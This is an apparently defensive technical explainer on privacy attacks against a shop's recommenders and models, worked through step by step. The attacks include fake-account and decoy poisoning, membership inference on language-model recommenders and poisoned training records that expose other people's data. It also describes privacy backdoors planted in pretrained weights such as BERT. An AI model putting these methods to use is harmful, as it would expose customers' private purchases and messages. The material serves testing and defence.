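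Take five customers of the shop and a recommender that uses two neighbours.

| Customer | Bread tin | Dough scraper | Digital scale | Kettle | Garlic press | Nicotine patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Ben | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| Carla | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Dev | ✓ | | | | ✓ | |
| Eva | | ✓ | | ✓ | | |

The attacker knows from Ana's reviews that she owns the tin, the scraper and the scale, and creates two fake accounts that buy all three. Suppose the system measures similarity by dividing the number of products two customers share by the square root of their totals multiplied together. The two fakes score 1 with each other. Ana scores 3/√(3×4), or 0.87, with each fake, compared with 0.67 for Ben, 0.41 for Dev and Eva, and 0.33 for Carla. Each fake's neighbours are therefore the other fake and Ana, so the system recommends nicotine patches to both fakes.

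Suppose Ben buys a digital scale. Ben also scores 0.87, and only one of the two can take the second place. If it goes to Ben, the fakes get a recommendation for a kettle, and the attacker wrongly concludes that Ana owns one.

The attack fails more often if the system compares customers only on the products they share. All five customers in the table share at least one product with the fakes, so they all get a perfect score. The system must then choose each fake's two neighbours from six tied accounts: the five customers and the other fake. If it breaks ties at random, the chance that Ana is one of the two is 1 in 3, and the chance of getting exactly Ana and the other fake is 1 in 15.

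Frey, Guerraoui and colleagues (2015) ran into this problem when they tested the attack in *Collaborative Filtering Under a Sybil Attack* ("Sybil" is a security term for a fake account). They used MovieLens-100k, a set of 100,000 film ratings from 943 people, and an open-source recommender that compared users only on the films both had rated. They set the recommender to use ten neighbours and created ten fake accounts for each target. All but 45 of the 943 users had at least one other user who counted as perfectly similar to them. When a target had two or more of these matches, none of the fake accounts got the intended neighbours, however much the attacker knew.

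Calandrino and colleagues had estimated that knowing about eight of a target's purchases would be enough for the attack in a dataset with hundreds of thousands of users. In the MovieLens test, an attacker who knew half of a target's ratings, or about 53 for an average user, guessed the rest correctly less than half the time. Attacking many people at once reduced accuracy further, because fake customers aimed at one person became neighbours of those aimed at another.

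This result is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on the similarity measure. Under the one used here, two people with a single film in common always match perfectly, even if one loved it and the other hated it. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that counting the other films might change their findings. A 2018 follow-up, also called *Collaborative Filtering Under a Sybil Attack*, found that similarity measures differ widely in how well they resist this attack. It proposes one meant to keep recommendations good while making the attacker's guesses poor. A shop therefore can't assume that its customers' resemblance to one another will protect them without checking which measure it uses.

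### Decoy items

Watching related-items lists reveals only what a customer buys after the attacker starts watching. Hidano, Murakami and colleagues (2020), in *Exposing Private User Behaviors of Collaborative Filtering via Model Inversion Techniques*, tried to infer purchases from any time in the past. In their attack, fake accounts link a sensitive item to a few harmless ones, called decoys. If the system later recommends a decoy to someone, that person probably chose the sensitive item.

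The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker picks a sensitive product, such as nicotine patches, and a few decoys that the system rarely recommends, such as an oven glove.
2. The attacker creates fake accounts whose ratings or purchases make the two kinds of product look alike.
3. The shop retrains its recommender on real and fake accounts together.
4. The attacker looks at the recommendations that real customers receive and flags anyone whose list contains enough decoys.

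The attacker doesn't need to see patches in anyone's recommendations. The system recommends only products a customer hasn't chosen yet, so it wouldn't show patches to a patch buyer anyway.

In matrix factorisation, two products are similar when their lists of numbers are close. Suppose the patches have the list (0.1, 1.0) and the oven glove has (0.6, 0.1). A patch buyer with the list (0.3, 1.2) has a predicted score of 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30 for the glove, too low for the glove to appear. A keen cook with the list (1.0, 0.1) has a score of 0.61. The fake accounts then change the glove's list to (0.2, 0.8). The patch buyer's score rises to 1.02 and the cook's falls to 0.28, so the glove now appears mainly to people who buy patches.

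To choose the fake ratings, Hidano and colleagues adapted the optimisation that Li and colleagues had used in 2016 to promote products. The new goal is to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{y\in Y}\lVert q_x-q_y^{*}\rVert^2+\sum_{x\in X}\lVert q_x-q_x^{*}\rVert^2+\mu\sum_i\lVert q_i-q_i^{*}\rVert^2$$

where

- $X$ is the set of sensitive items and $Y$ the set of decoys;
- $q$ is an item's list of numbers before the attack and $q^{*}$ its list afterwards;
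- the first term moves each decoy towards the sensitive items;
- the second keeps the sensitive items where they were, because the two kinds could otherwise become alike by both shrinking towards zero, and the system would recommend neither;
- the third limits the change to all items, and the attacker raises $\mu$ to make the fake accounts harder to detect.

The researchers tested the attack on two datasets. The first contained visits to places in Manhattan, recorded by the Foursquare app. The sensitive item was a hospital that 18 of the 1,722 users had visited, and the three decoys were a restaurant, a music venue and a bus line. The second was a MovieLens sample. Its sensitive item was a film tagged "adultery" that 20 of the 814 users had given five stars, and there were five decoys.

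The tests measured precision (the share of flagged people who had chosen the sensitive item) and recall (the share of people who had chosen the item whom the attack flagged). The results are averages over 20 runs, with fake accounts equal to 5% of users.

| Dataset | Fake accounts | Decoys needed for a flag | Precision | Recall | Precision of picking a user at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foursquare | 86 | All 3 | 100% | 50% | 1.05% |
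| MovieLens | 41 | All 5 | 74.6% | 23.5% | 2.46% |

On Foursquare, the attacker identified about nine of the 18 hospital visitors with no false alarms. On MovieLens, the attacker flagged about six people and was right about nearly five. These are the strongest published results here for fake accounts exposing real histories, but the comparison is with picking a user at random, which is easy to beat. The experiment doesn't show how much the attacker could have guessed from people's other recommendations without the fake accounts.

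The attacker also needs several things that an outsider may not have:

- They must know that the system uses matrix factorisation, and roughly how many users and items it has.
- They need the items' lists of numbers, or an estimate of them. Hidano and colleagues built estimates from the ratings of users with public profiles, and the attack improved as more profiles became visible. Even with none, fake accounts that simply gave top ratings to both the sensitive item and the decoys had some success.
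- They must see each victim's recommendations, apart from any sensitive items.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet at a shop. The researchers suggest that an attacker could see recommendations that people share on social networks or reveal through public comments. A more worrying attacker is someone close to the victim, such as a partner who reads the shop's marketing emails on a shared tablet. That person can see one customer's recommendations, whereas the experiment assumed the attacker could see everyone's.

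The number of accounts is another obstacle. At the shop, 5% of 200,000 customers is 10,000 accounts. But as with attacks that promote a product, the ratio of fake accounts to people who really chose the item may matter more. On Foursquare, that ratio was nearly five to one. If 400 customers have bought patches, the same ratio gives about 1,900 fake accounts, and the attacker has to buy patches and decoys with each one.

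To test detection, the researchers used a program that learns what ordinary accounts look like and flags those that differ. It caught every fake account when the attacker did not try to hide them. When the attacker raised $\mu$ to hide them, it caught 42.5% on Foursquare and 71.6% on MovieLens. Hiding the accounts also weakened the attack, to 70.8% precision and 23.3% recall on Foursquare, and 42.5% precision and 15% recall on MovieLens. These figures seem to come from runs in which the flagged accounts stayed in the training data, so a shop that deleted them and retrained would probably weaken the attack further.

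### Membership inference without poisoning

Most recent work on privacy attacks against recommenders doesn't use fake accounts. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks that infer whether the training data included a person, one of the person's interactions with an item, or a social tie between two people. The second kind usually reveals the most about purchases. But an interaction's absence from the training data doesn't prove that the person didn't buy the item, because a shop may leave some purchases out of training.

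A common method compares a person's recommendations with their known history. If they are similar, the system has probably learned from that history. One version uses an empty account to see what the shop recommends to strangers, then checks whether the victim's recommendations are closer to the victim's history or to that default list. The empty account is used only to view recommendations, so it doesn't poison the system's data. According to the survey, lists of ten or fewer items often give only a weak signal.

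These attacks may be easier in experiments than in practice. *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems* (2025) criticises earlier tests for treating everyone outside the training data as a new user with no history. An attack can pass such a test simply by detecting whether the recommendations are personalised. A fairer comparison would use people whose histories weren't in the training data. The paper reports that its attack remains effective against hybrid recommenders, even when differential privacy gives some protection.

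A language-model recommender can also leak customer data through its prompt, which may include examples of real customers' histories and the recommendations that followed. In their 2025 study, He and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the victim's history and past recommendations, and wants to find out whether they are in the prompt. In one attack, the attacker sends an ordinary request based on that history and counts how many of the old recommendations come back. The best cut-off for deciding that the victim's example was in the prompt was around six to ten repeated items. In the other, the attacker replaces some of the history with unrelated items. If the recommendations barely change, the victim's example is probably in the prompt.

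In the study, the replaced items are called "poisoned", but they appear only in the attacker's own request and never enter the training data. Both attacks worked well across the models tested. Telling the model to keep its examples secret stopped people from getting them just by asking, but it didn't reliably stop either attack. Using a second model to check the output helped with beauty products but was less reliable for films and books. A shop could avoid this leak by using invented examples in the prompt.

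*Membership Inference Attack against Large Language Model-based Recommendation Systems* covers an attack on customer data used in fine-tuning. Against one model, the attack was right 85% of the time on film preferences and 87% on books, but only about 65% on music and web bookmarks. The attacker already had 5% of the training records and also used the model's numerical outputs, which a public list of recommendations doesn't show. The paper gives no true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, so it's hard to tell how many individuals an attacker could identify with confidence.

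| Attack | Fake accounts in the training data | What the attacker has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Calandrino and colleagues, passive | None | Public lists, over weeks or months |
| Calandrino and colleagues, active | As many as the system uses neighbours | The fake accounts' own recommendations |
| Hidano and colleagues | 1% to 5% of users | The victim's recommendations |
| Comparing recommendations with history | None | The victim's history and recommendations |
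| He and colleagues, examples in prompts | None | The victim's history, past recommendations and new replies |
| *Membership Inference Attack against Large Language Model-based Recommendation Systems* | None | Some training records and the model's numerical outputs |

A membership inference attack may succeed because the recommender leaks information even without fake accounts, in which case deleting them won't help. A successful attack is therefore not evidence that fake accounts caused the leak.

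### A test with planted customers

The shop can measure the effect of fake accounts on a copy of its system. It needs test customers whose purchases it controls, a fixed number of fake accounts, and a run without any fakes to compare against. For the decoy attack, the steps are:

1. Invent 200 test customers with realistic and varied histories. Choose 100 of them at random to have bought nicotine patches as well. Because the choice is random, nothing else in their histories hints at the patches.
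2. Choose three slow-selling decoys, and decide in advance that two decoys in a customer's list count as a flag.
3. Retrain without fake accounts and save each test customer's recommendations.
4. Retrain with 1,000 fake accounts that buy random products. This shows how far any large group of new accounts disturbs the lists.
5. Replace them with 1,000 accounts that buy patches and the decoys, and retrain again.
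6. Remove health products from the saved lists, and have someone who doesn't know which customers bought patches apply the rule.
7. Swap the two groups, so that the other 100 have bought the patches, and repeat. Do the whole test several times with different random starting values.

Creating the test customers in pairs that differ only in the patches would give each one a near-perfect match, which could hide a leak in a system that compares customers.

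The results might look like this:

| Run | Patch buyers flagged (of 100) | Others flagged (of 100) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fake accounts | 3 | 3 | 50% | 3% |
| 1,000 random fakes | 4 | 3 | 57% | 4% |
| 1,000 decoy fakes | 30 | 2 | 94% | 30% |

The decoys raised recall from 3% or 4% to 30%. The 94% precision depends on half of the test customers having bought patches, whereas only 400 of the shop's 200,000 real customers have. With the same recall and false-positive rate, an attacker who could see everyone's recommendations would correctly flag 120 people and wrongly flag 3,992, so only 3% of the flags would be right. The 94% applies to someone who already thinks there's an even chance that a particular person bought patches, such as a suspicious partner.

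With only 100 non-buyers, the test can't measure a false-alarm rate much below 1%. The shop knows which of its real customers haven't bought patches, so it can count false alarms among them too.

The copied-history attack needs a slightly different test. The shop should attack one planted customer at a time, because simultaneous attacks interfere with each other, and use as many fakes as the recommender uses neighbours. It should give the attacker eight of the customer's purchases, then half of them. The fakes help only if the attacker does better than someone guessing from the same purchases without them, for instance by naming the products that other buyers of those items most often choose. To test the passive attack, staff can add one purchase to a planted customer's history, let the nightly retraining run, and check whether the related-items lists reveal it.

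A high score in the run without fake customers would be the worst result, because it would mean the recommendations reveal real customers' purchases to anyone who can see them.

### Making histories harder to recover

A shop that compares customers can recommend a product only if, say, five neighbours have bought it, so that Ana's purchase alone never causes patches to be recommended. The shop should count only established customers towards the five, such as people with paid orders over several months. Otherwise the attacker can give patches to four of the fakes, and another fake account will reach the threshold for patches only if Ana bought them too. Raising the number of neighbours from ten to 100 isn't enough, because the attacker can create 100 fakes. None of these studies tested a rule that counts only established customers, so the shop should include it in its own test.

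Delaying updates makes it harder to infer a customer's purchases by watching for changes. Calandrino and colleagues suggest adding purchases of unpopular products to the related-items figures only a few times a year. Their Last.fm experiment shows why this might help. The site updated only once in four months, which mixed each person's listening with that of millions of others. However, the shop would be slow to notice a sudden rise in demand for an obscure product. Delays also do little against decoys or copied histories, because both can expose purchases made long ago.

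Shorter related-items lists also help, since a single purchase can most easily change the lower positions. Limits on automated access help less. The Hunch attack needed 500 to 2,500 requests a day for each target, and the site allowed 5,000.

Keeping purchases of health goods out of the recommender's training data is the most reliable protection. Hiding patches from the recommendations isn't enough, because a decoy attack works without showing them. If the training data doesn't include patch purchases, fake accounts can't link the oven glove to them. A customer opt-out should also remove the purchase from the training data. In 2011 Amazon let people stop a purchase from affecting their own recommendations, but it could still affect other people's.

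If a shop withholds a sensitive product from its recommender, the recommender can still learn from related purchases. Someone who buys a pregnancy test may soon buy folic acid and then a cot, and a recommender that learns from the cot can reveal much the same thing as one that learns from the test. The shop should therefore check which other products buyers of sensitive products choose unusually often, and repeat the planted-customer test with those products as the target.

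## Testing whether poisoned records make a model reveal other records

Fake accounts can use decoy items to make a recommender reveal purchases, and other models are at risk too. A shop may also have models that predict who will buy again, score customers or answer support messages, and outsiders can write to part of the data each one is trained on. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who adds a few records to a training set can learn about other people's records in it without having access to them.

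### The privacy game

The paper adds poisoning to the guessing game that defines membership inference, with the company as the challenger:

1. The challenger collects a training set, then secretly draws one more record, the target, from a list of possibilities that the attacker knows.
2. The attacker hands over some poisoned records.
3. The challenger trains a model on the training set, the poison and the target together.
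4. The attacker sends the model inputs and reads its outputs.
5. The attacker guesses which possibility the challenger drew.

Without step 2, this is an ordinary privacy attack. The type of attack depends on the list of possibilities. In membership inference, the list contains a person's record and "no record". In attribute inference, it contains two versions of a record. In data extraction, it contains every value a secret could take, such as all million six-digit codes.

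To be useful to an attacker, poisoned records must make the model's answer depend on whether the real target record is in the training data. Adding many correct copies of the target doesn't work, because the copies alone are enough to make the model very confident about that record. It would be just as confident if the real record were missing, so the attacker learns nothing.

For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new case the majority label among the $k$ most similar training records. Suppose the shop trains one with $k=3$ on patch buyers only, to predict who will reorder, and shows a refill reminder to anyone the model labels "yes". The model uses age, postcode and other purchases, all of which the attacker knows for a customer called Ana. The attacker creates three accounts that buy patches. Two have Ana's exact details, and only one of those reorders. The third has slightly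 different details and doesn't reorder. After training, the attacker opens a new account with Ana's details and checks whether the reminder appears.

| Is Ana in the training set? | Three nearest records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Ana (yes), exact copy (yes), exact copy (no) | Reminder |
| No | Exact copy (yes), exact copy (no), near-copy (no) | No reminder |

Ana's record breaks the tie, so the attacker can tell whether Ana bought patches by viewing the page once. If the attacker had added three exact copies that all reorder, the reminder would have appeared whether or not Ana bought patches. The method works only if no other customer's details are as close to Ana's as the near-copy's are. The attacker must also have guessed Ana's label correctly. If Ana bought patches once and never reordered, the reminder would not appear, just as if she had never bought them.

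### Results on neural networks

A single training record rarely determines a neural network's output, partly because training involves randomness. Tramèr and colleagues therefore added copies of the target record with a wrong label to the training data. This made the correctly labelled original, if present, look like a mistake, so it had an unusually large effect on the model.

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Adding eight mislabelled copies of a photo, about 0.03% of the training set, raised the attack's true-positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. One photo of a ship shows why. Without poison, models that had trained on the photo were 99.99% to 100% confident that it was a ship, and models that hadn't were 99.98% to 100% confident. With 16 mislabelled copies, models that had trained on the photo were 0.4% to 28.5% confident,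 and models that hadn't were 0% to 2.4% confident, so any confidence above 2.4% showed that the model had trained on it.

The poison helped most with photos that had been hard to detect. For the safest 5%, four mislabelled copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43%. If this carries over to shopping data, customers can't rely on an ordinary history to keep them hidden. The copies had to share the same wrong label, and giving them four different labels worked worse than adding no poison.

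The researchers tested attribute inference on a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, using census records on 48,842 people. The attacker knew every detail in a person's record except their stated gender. Adding 16 records with the wrong income label, half for each gender, raised the attack's true-positive rate from 1% to 30% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Without poisoned records, the attack did worse than guessing gender from the person's other details, so access to the model appeared to add nothing. With four or more, the attack did better than guessing.

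To test data extraction, researchers planted a random six-digit number after a passage of text in a small language model's training data. The attacker ranked all million possible numbers by the probability the model gave them after that passage. Adding 64 poisoned sentences, which repeated the passage followed by zeros, reduced the median number of guesses needed to find the planted number from 9,018 to 230.

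The figure of 230 also depends on the attacker choosing the text before the secret, such as a piece of computer code. When the attacker had no control over that text, the 64 sentences reduced the guesswork only about 3.5-fold on average. At the shop, an outside seller could choose that text by messaging a customer first, provided the shop trains on whole conversations.

A business partner could add far more than 64 records. In another test, the attacker supplied half of the training data, as a company might when two firms pool customer records to train a joint model. The attacker gave all of its own photos the same label, which raised the true-positive rate for everyone else's photos from 9% to 16%. Cryptography that hides each firm's data from the other doesn't prevent this, because the leak comes from the finished model.

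### Poison that looks correctly labelled

Staff who check labels could catch a photo of a ship labelled "frog". *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents poison designed to pass such a check. The attack targets a whole class, such as aeroplanes. It slightly changes the pixels in photos of other things until a pretrained image model represents each one almost as it would an aeroplane. A poisoned photo of a dog still looks like a dog to a person and is labelled "dog", but the classifier learns from it as something that resembles an aeroplane.

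On one set of photos, the poisoning raised the attack's AUC from 0.58 to 0.88. (AUC is the chance that the attack scores a random training record above a random outside record, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of training photos the attack detected rose only from 1.5% to 3.9%, even though the attacker added one poisoned photo for every ten real ones. The attacker also had to know which pretrained model the company used. When the company fine-tuned that model instead of leaving it fixed, the effect almost disappeared.

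Purchase records have no pixels to adjust, so this method has no obvious equivalent in marketing. An attacker may not need one, because if a fake account copies Ana's history and then ignores an offer, "ignored the offer" is its correct label. Checking labels would not expose the account, but checking its behaviour might.

### How well the attack transfers to marketing models

Outsiders rarely see a marketing model's confidence, only whether a customer gets an offer. In *Chameleon*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) found that the original poisoning method fails when the attacker sees only the predicted label, because too many mislabelled copies of the target record make the model get it wrong whether or not it trained on the real one. Their attack adds copies one at a time and stops once imitation models trained without the target start to get it wrong. On Purchase-100, a standard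 shopping dataset, the attack had a true-positive rate of 45.8% at a 1% false-positive rate. The attacker needed similar shopping data to train the imitation models.

Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *TabPATE*, tested models that read a table of labelled records with each request instead of training on them. Adding 20 mislabelled copies of the target record to the table raised the attack's average true-positive rate from 17.3% to 75.4% at a 1% false-positive rate. The effect varied widely between datasets. The rate rose from 4.7% to 99.8% on German credit records, but only from 1.1% to 15% on blood-donation records, where adding five or ten copies made the attack less effective than adding none. The researchers tested records from a bank's marketing campaign only without poisoning, and that attack detected 8.6% of the records in the table.

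Two 2026 papers cover language models. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studied models fine-tuned on conversations that users contribute, which is close to training an assistant on support messages. One malicious user added 50 poisoned examples and could see only the finished model's replies. Near-verbatim extraction of other users' instructions rose to as much as 3.71 times the rate without poison. As with hit rates, this multiple is hard to interpret without the starting rate. The best filter missed most of the poisoned examples. The data came from sets of reasoning problems rather than from customers.

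In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows how a sentence begins, such as "SSN number for Alice is", but not the number that follows. The attacker writes about 100 versions of the sentence with random numbers and puts a short string of words, chosen by software, before each one. Training on these versions makes wrong numbers less likely when the sentence appears without the string, so the real number stands out. The researchers planted 100 secrets in each model. Depending on the model, 54% to 100% of the secrets then received a probability above one half, compared with at most 1% without poison. Training made 20 passes over the data, which encourages memorisation, and the attacker needed a model with the same architecture.

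| Marketing model | What the attacker must know | What an outsider usually sees | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase prediction | Most of the target's record, and what counts as a "yes" | An offer or reminder | Chaudhari and colleagues: shopping records, with poison |
| Customer scoring | Most of the target's record and the likely outcome | Often nothing; at most an acceptance or refusal | Wahdany and colleagues: credit records with poison, bank marketing records without |
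| Language model fine-tuned on support messages | The words before a secret, or the topic | Replies, without probabilities | Furukawa and Oprea: reasoning problems; Al Mamun and colleagues: planted ID numbers |

None of these studies attacked a live marketing system. The support assistant looks the most exposed of the three, because any customer can add to its training data and read its replies. Attacks on purchase prediction, like decoy attacks, mainly suit someone close to the victim who already knows most of the record. The attacker may not need an exact match. When Tramèr and colleagues gave the attacker only a similar photo, the true-positive rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6. Customer scores are the hardest to attack from outside, but a partner company that receives the scores could attack them much more easily.

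### Limiting what any record can reveal

Differential privacy works whether or not the shop can recognise the poison. Formally, a training method $M$ has this guarantee if

$$P[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

where

- $D$ and $D'$ are any two training sets that differ by one record;
- $S$ is any set of models that training might produce;
- $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and smaller values are stricter;
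- $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, often 0.00001.

The inequality holds for every pair of training sets, including pairs in which an attacker wrote some of the records. Because it limits the influence of every record, poisoning can't make Ana's record decide the model's output. The usual way to enforce this limit is DP-SGD, which restricts how far each record can move the model at every training step and adds random noise.

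Now let $S$ be the set of models for which an attacker would say "Ana was in the training data". The left side becomes the true-positive rate (TPR) and the probability on the right becomes the false-positive rate (FPR):

$$\text{TPR}\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{FPR}+\delta$$

The table leaves out $\delta$ and uses a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The last column uses the earlier case, in which the shop trains its assistant on 20,000 customers' chats and an attacker tests all 200,000 names. This gives 180 wrong flags.

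| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest possible true-positive rate | Most correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 54 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% | 1,092 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 298%, so no limit | 20,000 |

At most 23% of the attacker's flags can be correct at $\varepsilon=1$, and at most 86% at $\varepsilon=4$. At $\varepsilon=8$, the bound gives no protection at this false-positive rate.

Known attacks are often much less successful than the bound allows. Against image models, the true-positive rate of Chaudhari and colleagues' attack fell from 22.6% to zero at $\varepsilon=50$, a setting that guarantees almost no privacy. A loose privacy budget may therefore stop today's attacks, but a shop that relies on one assumes that nobody will find a better attack.

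Al Mamun and colleagues test a candidate number by checking how sharply the model's error rises when they change its digits. Their results don't support their claim that this gets around differential privacy. The true number ranked first only when $\varepsilon$ was infinite, which gives no privacy guarantee. At $\varepsilon=10$, it ranked somewhere in the top 100 and scored lower than the average wrong number.

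**A record or a customer**

The guarantee covers one record. If a record is a single support message and Ana has sent eight, a budget of 1 per message adds up to 8 for Ana, which is the table's row with no protection. The shop wants $D$ and $D'$ to differ by everything one customer contributed. It can train on at most four messages per customer, which lowers Ana's total to 4, or it can limit the combined influence of all Ana's messages at each training step, which usually takes more noise for the same $\varepsilon$. Either way, the shop has to know which accounts belong to the same person. The guarantee for Ana also doesn't cover facts about Ana in other people's messages, such as an address that Ana's sister typed into a gift order.

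**The cost in accuracy**

In Chaudhari and colleagues' image test, accuracy fell from 84.3% without differential privacy to 54.8% at $\varepsilon=8$ and 49.4% at $\varepsilon=4$. Wahdany and colleagues used a different method on tabular data and lost less accuracy. They split the real records among several copies of a model, had the copies vote on the labels of invented records, and added noise to the votes. The model in use then receives only the invented records. Balanced accuracy, which is 50% for random guessing, fell from 76.7% to 71.2% at $\varepsilon=10$ and 55.6% at $\varepsilon=1$. On the bank marketing data, the score fell from 0.745 to 0.638 at $\varepsilon=10$. They tested this defence only against an attack that did not use poisoned records.

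In these tests, most settings that kept the models useful gave a formal privacy guarantee that was weak or meaningless. The noise usually harms a model less when the training set is larger, because the same amount is spread over more records, so the shop should measure the effect on its own data.

Ordinary measures against overfitting reduce a model's accuracy less than differential privacy does. Chen and colleagues found that penalising large weights made their attack little better than guessing. In one model, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 84% to 80%, while differential privacy lowered it to 74%. But these measures don't guarantee protection against a different attack.

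### A test with planted secrets

The shop can test its support assistant by planting secrets in a copy of the training data and trying to get them back:

1. Write 200 invented support messages, each with its own random six-digit collection code. Choose 100 at random to go into the training data and hold back the rest.
2. Fine-tune the model without poison. For each message, give the model the words before the code and rank all million codes by probability.
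3. Correct each score with a model that has trained on none of the messages. This matters because language models tend to find 123456 more likely than 604817 whatever they have trained on.
4. Fine-tune again with poison for ten planted and ten held-back messages. For each, add 64 messages with the same opening and a wrong ending. Repeat with other groups of messages.
5. Fine-tune once more with the same number of harmless extra messages, to check that the poison itself makes the difference.
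6. Repeat the attack through the public chat window, where the tester sees only replies.

Tramèr and colleagues report such results as exposure, measured in bits:

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(\text{number of possible codes})-\log_2(\text{rank of the true code})$$

Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses needed to find a code. A held-back code should rank around 500,000th, which is an exposure of 1 bit, while a code ranked first has an exposure of about 20 bits.

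Suppose the planted codes have a median rank of 40,000 without poison and 300 with it, while the held-back codes stay near 500,000. The poison has then cut the number of guesses needed to find a typical planted code by a factor of about 130. If no code appears in the public chat, the model still leaks the codes, but the tester has found no way to exploit the leak without seeing the model's probabilities. The shop should then keep those probabilities away from outsiders, including partner companies.

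The same test can expose a faulty privacy guarantee. If we ignore $\delta$, the bound requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least $\ln(\text{TPR}/\text{FPR})$. If the shop's software reports $\varepsilon=1$ but an attack reliably detects 20% of planted messages at a 1% false-positive rate, the true value is at least $\ln(20)$, or about 3, so the software or its settings must contain an error. As in the planted-customer test, 100 held-back messages are too few to measure a 1% false-positive rate accurately.

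### How the test can mislead

If none of the 100 planted codes leaks, the true leak rate could still be about 3%, or 1,500 codes if the real data held 50,000. The result also depends on the text around the codes. Tramèr and colleagues found that secrets leaked more after computer code or random words than after ordinary sentences, so strange test messages can exaggerate the risk to normal ones. Testing ordinary messages without poison can understate the risk, because an attacker can use poison to make ordinary records as easy to expose as unusual ones. The poisoned run in step 4 addresses this. It should try several amounts of poison, since in Al Mamun and colleagues' test, 50 poisoned examples per secret barely worked and 500 worked worse than 100.

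Attackers can also poison training data to make membership tests give wrong answers, as Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) did with fine-tuned language models in *What Really is a Member?*. Because models also learn from near-copies, some researchers count a text as a member if the training data contains a similar text, such as one that shares seven consecutive word fragments with it. The attack exploits the difference between that definition and what the tests measure. To hide a member, it replaces a similar training text with one that still shares the seven fragments but is otherwise different. To make an outside text look like a member, it adds ten texts that don't share seven consecutive fragments with it but affect the model much as the outside text would.

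The best test's AUC fell from 0.647 to 0.089, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it usually ranked texts outside the training data above texts in it. Tests that did better on clean data tended to get worse by more. Pooling scores from many texts didn't help, because the pooled test also gave the wrong answers.

The shop's planted codes are less vulnerable, because this method hides a member by replacing its text, and the shop can check that its exact messages are still in the training data. An attacker who learns the held-back messages could still cause false alarms by planting imitations of them. The shop should write the test messages after it has fixed the training set, keep them secret, and search the data for anything similar. It should be equally careful when an outsider presents a membership score as proof that the shop trained on their messages. The training files and the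 logs of what went into them are better evidence than the score.

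## Vetting pretrained models and code before training on customer data

Even clean training records can leak if the model trained on them was built to leak data. Most shops download a language model that someone else has pretrained, then fine-tune it on their own data.

Suppose the example shop fine-tunes a downloaded model on the chats of 20,000 customers. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights that came in the file, so whoever set those weights could influence which details the model keeps and how to extract them. Staff can't check for this by reading the file, which holds billions of unlabelled numbers. If the model comes with its own program code, the shop also runs that code on a machine that holds the chats.

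### A unit that stores one record

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) describe a way to tamper with a model's weights so that fine-tuning writes individual training records into them. They do this with a "data trap", a single unit of the network that stores one record and then shuts off.

A unit multiplies each input number by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero if it isn't. Training changes the unit's weights only when the output is above zero. The attacker sets the trap so that almost every record gives zero. When a rare record $\hat x$ does set it off, training changes the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ as follows:

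$$w' = w - c\,\hat x, \qquad b' = b - c$$

The number $c$ depends on the model's error and the size of the training step. An attacker who knows the original weights and bias and can read the new ones can recover $\hat x$ by dividing the change in the weights by the change in the bias.

Suppose a record shows whether a customer bought a bread tin, a kettle and nicotine patches, in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A customer who bought everything except the kettle has the record (1, 0, 1). If $c$ is 50, the weights fall by (50, 0, 50) and the bias falls by 50. Dividing the change in the weights by the change in the bias gives (1, 0, 1), the original record. This update also shuts the trap, because every later record now gives a total at least 50 lower than before. The output stays at zero, and thousands of further training steps leave the stored record unchanged.

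The trap shuts only if $c$ is positive, which requires the model to misclassify the record. A trap that fires pushes the model towards an arbitrary answer, and with $C$ possible answers, that answer is right by chance about $1/C$ of the time. In that case the trap opens wider, and later records mix with the first. The expected yield from $k$ well-set traps is therefore

$$k\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)$$

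With 64 traps and a model that sorts messages into 10 departments, this gives 64 × 0.9, or about 58 records. If the model only predicts whether a customer will reorder, it has two possible answers and the yield falls to 32 records.

Feng and Tramèr put 64 traps in a small network and trained it on 10,000 photos in ten classes. Most of the recovered images were nearly indistinguishable from the originals, though some blended two photos and others were unreadable. They also built traps into two widely used kinds of transformer. They recovered recognisable greyscale copies of whole training photos from an image model. One run on BERT, a text model fine-tuned on 5,452 short questions, produced 16 reconstructions. Most matched a training question almost word for word, sometimes with stray words at the end, while one jumbled four questions together.

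This attack takes a few records rather than the whole dataset, and it has other limits:

- To recover records from the transformers, the attacker must read the fine-tuned weights. With queries alone, Feng and Tramèr recovered a photo only from the small network, using inputs that an ordinary chat window wouldn't accept.
- The shop must retrain all the weights. Many companies use LoRA instead, which freezes the downloaded weights and trains a small add-on. A trap in frozen weights records nothing.
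- The traps made the image model worse. Its accuracy on one set of photos was 82.6%, compared with 95.0% for the original. The shop would need a clean version to notice this, and an attacker could hide the loss by starting from a better model.

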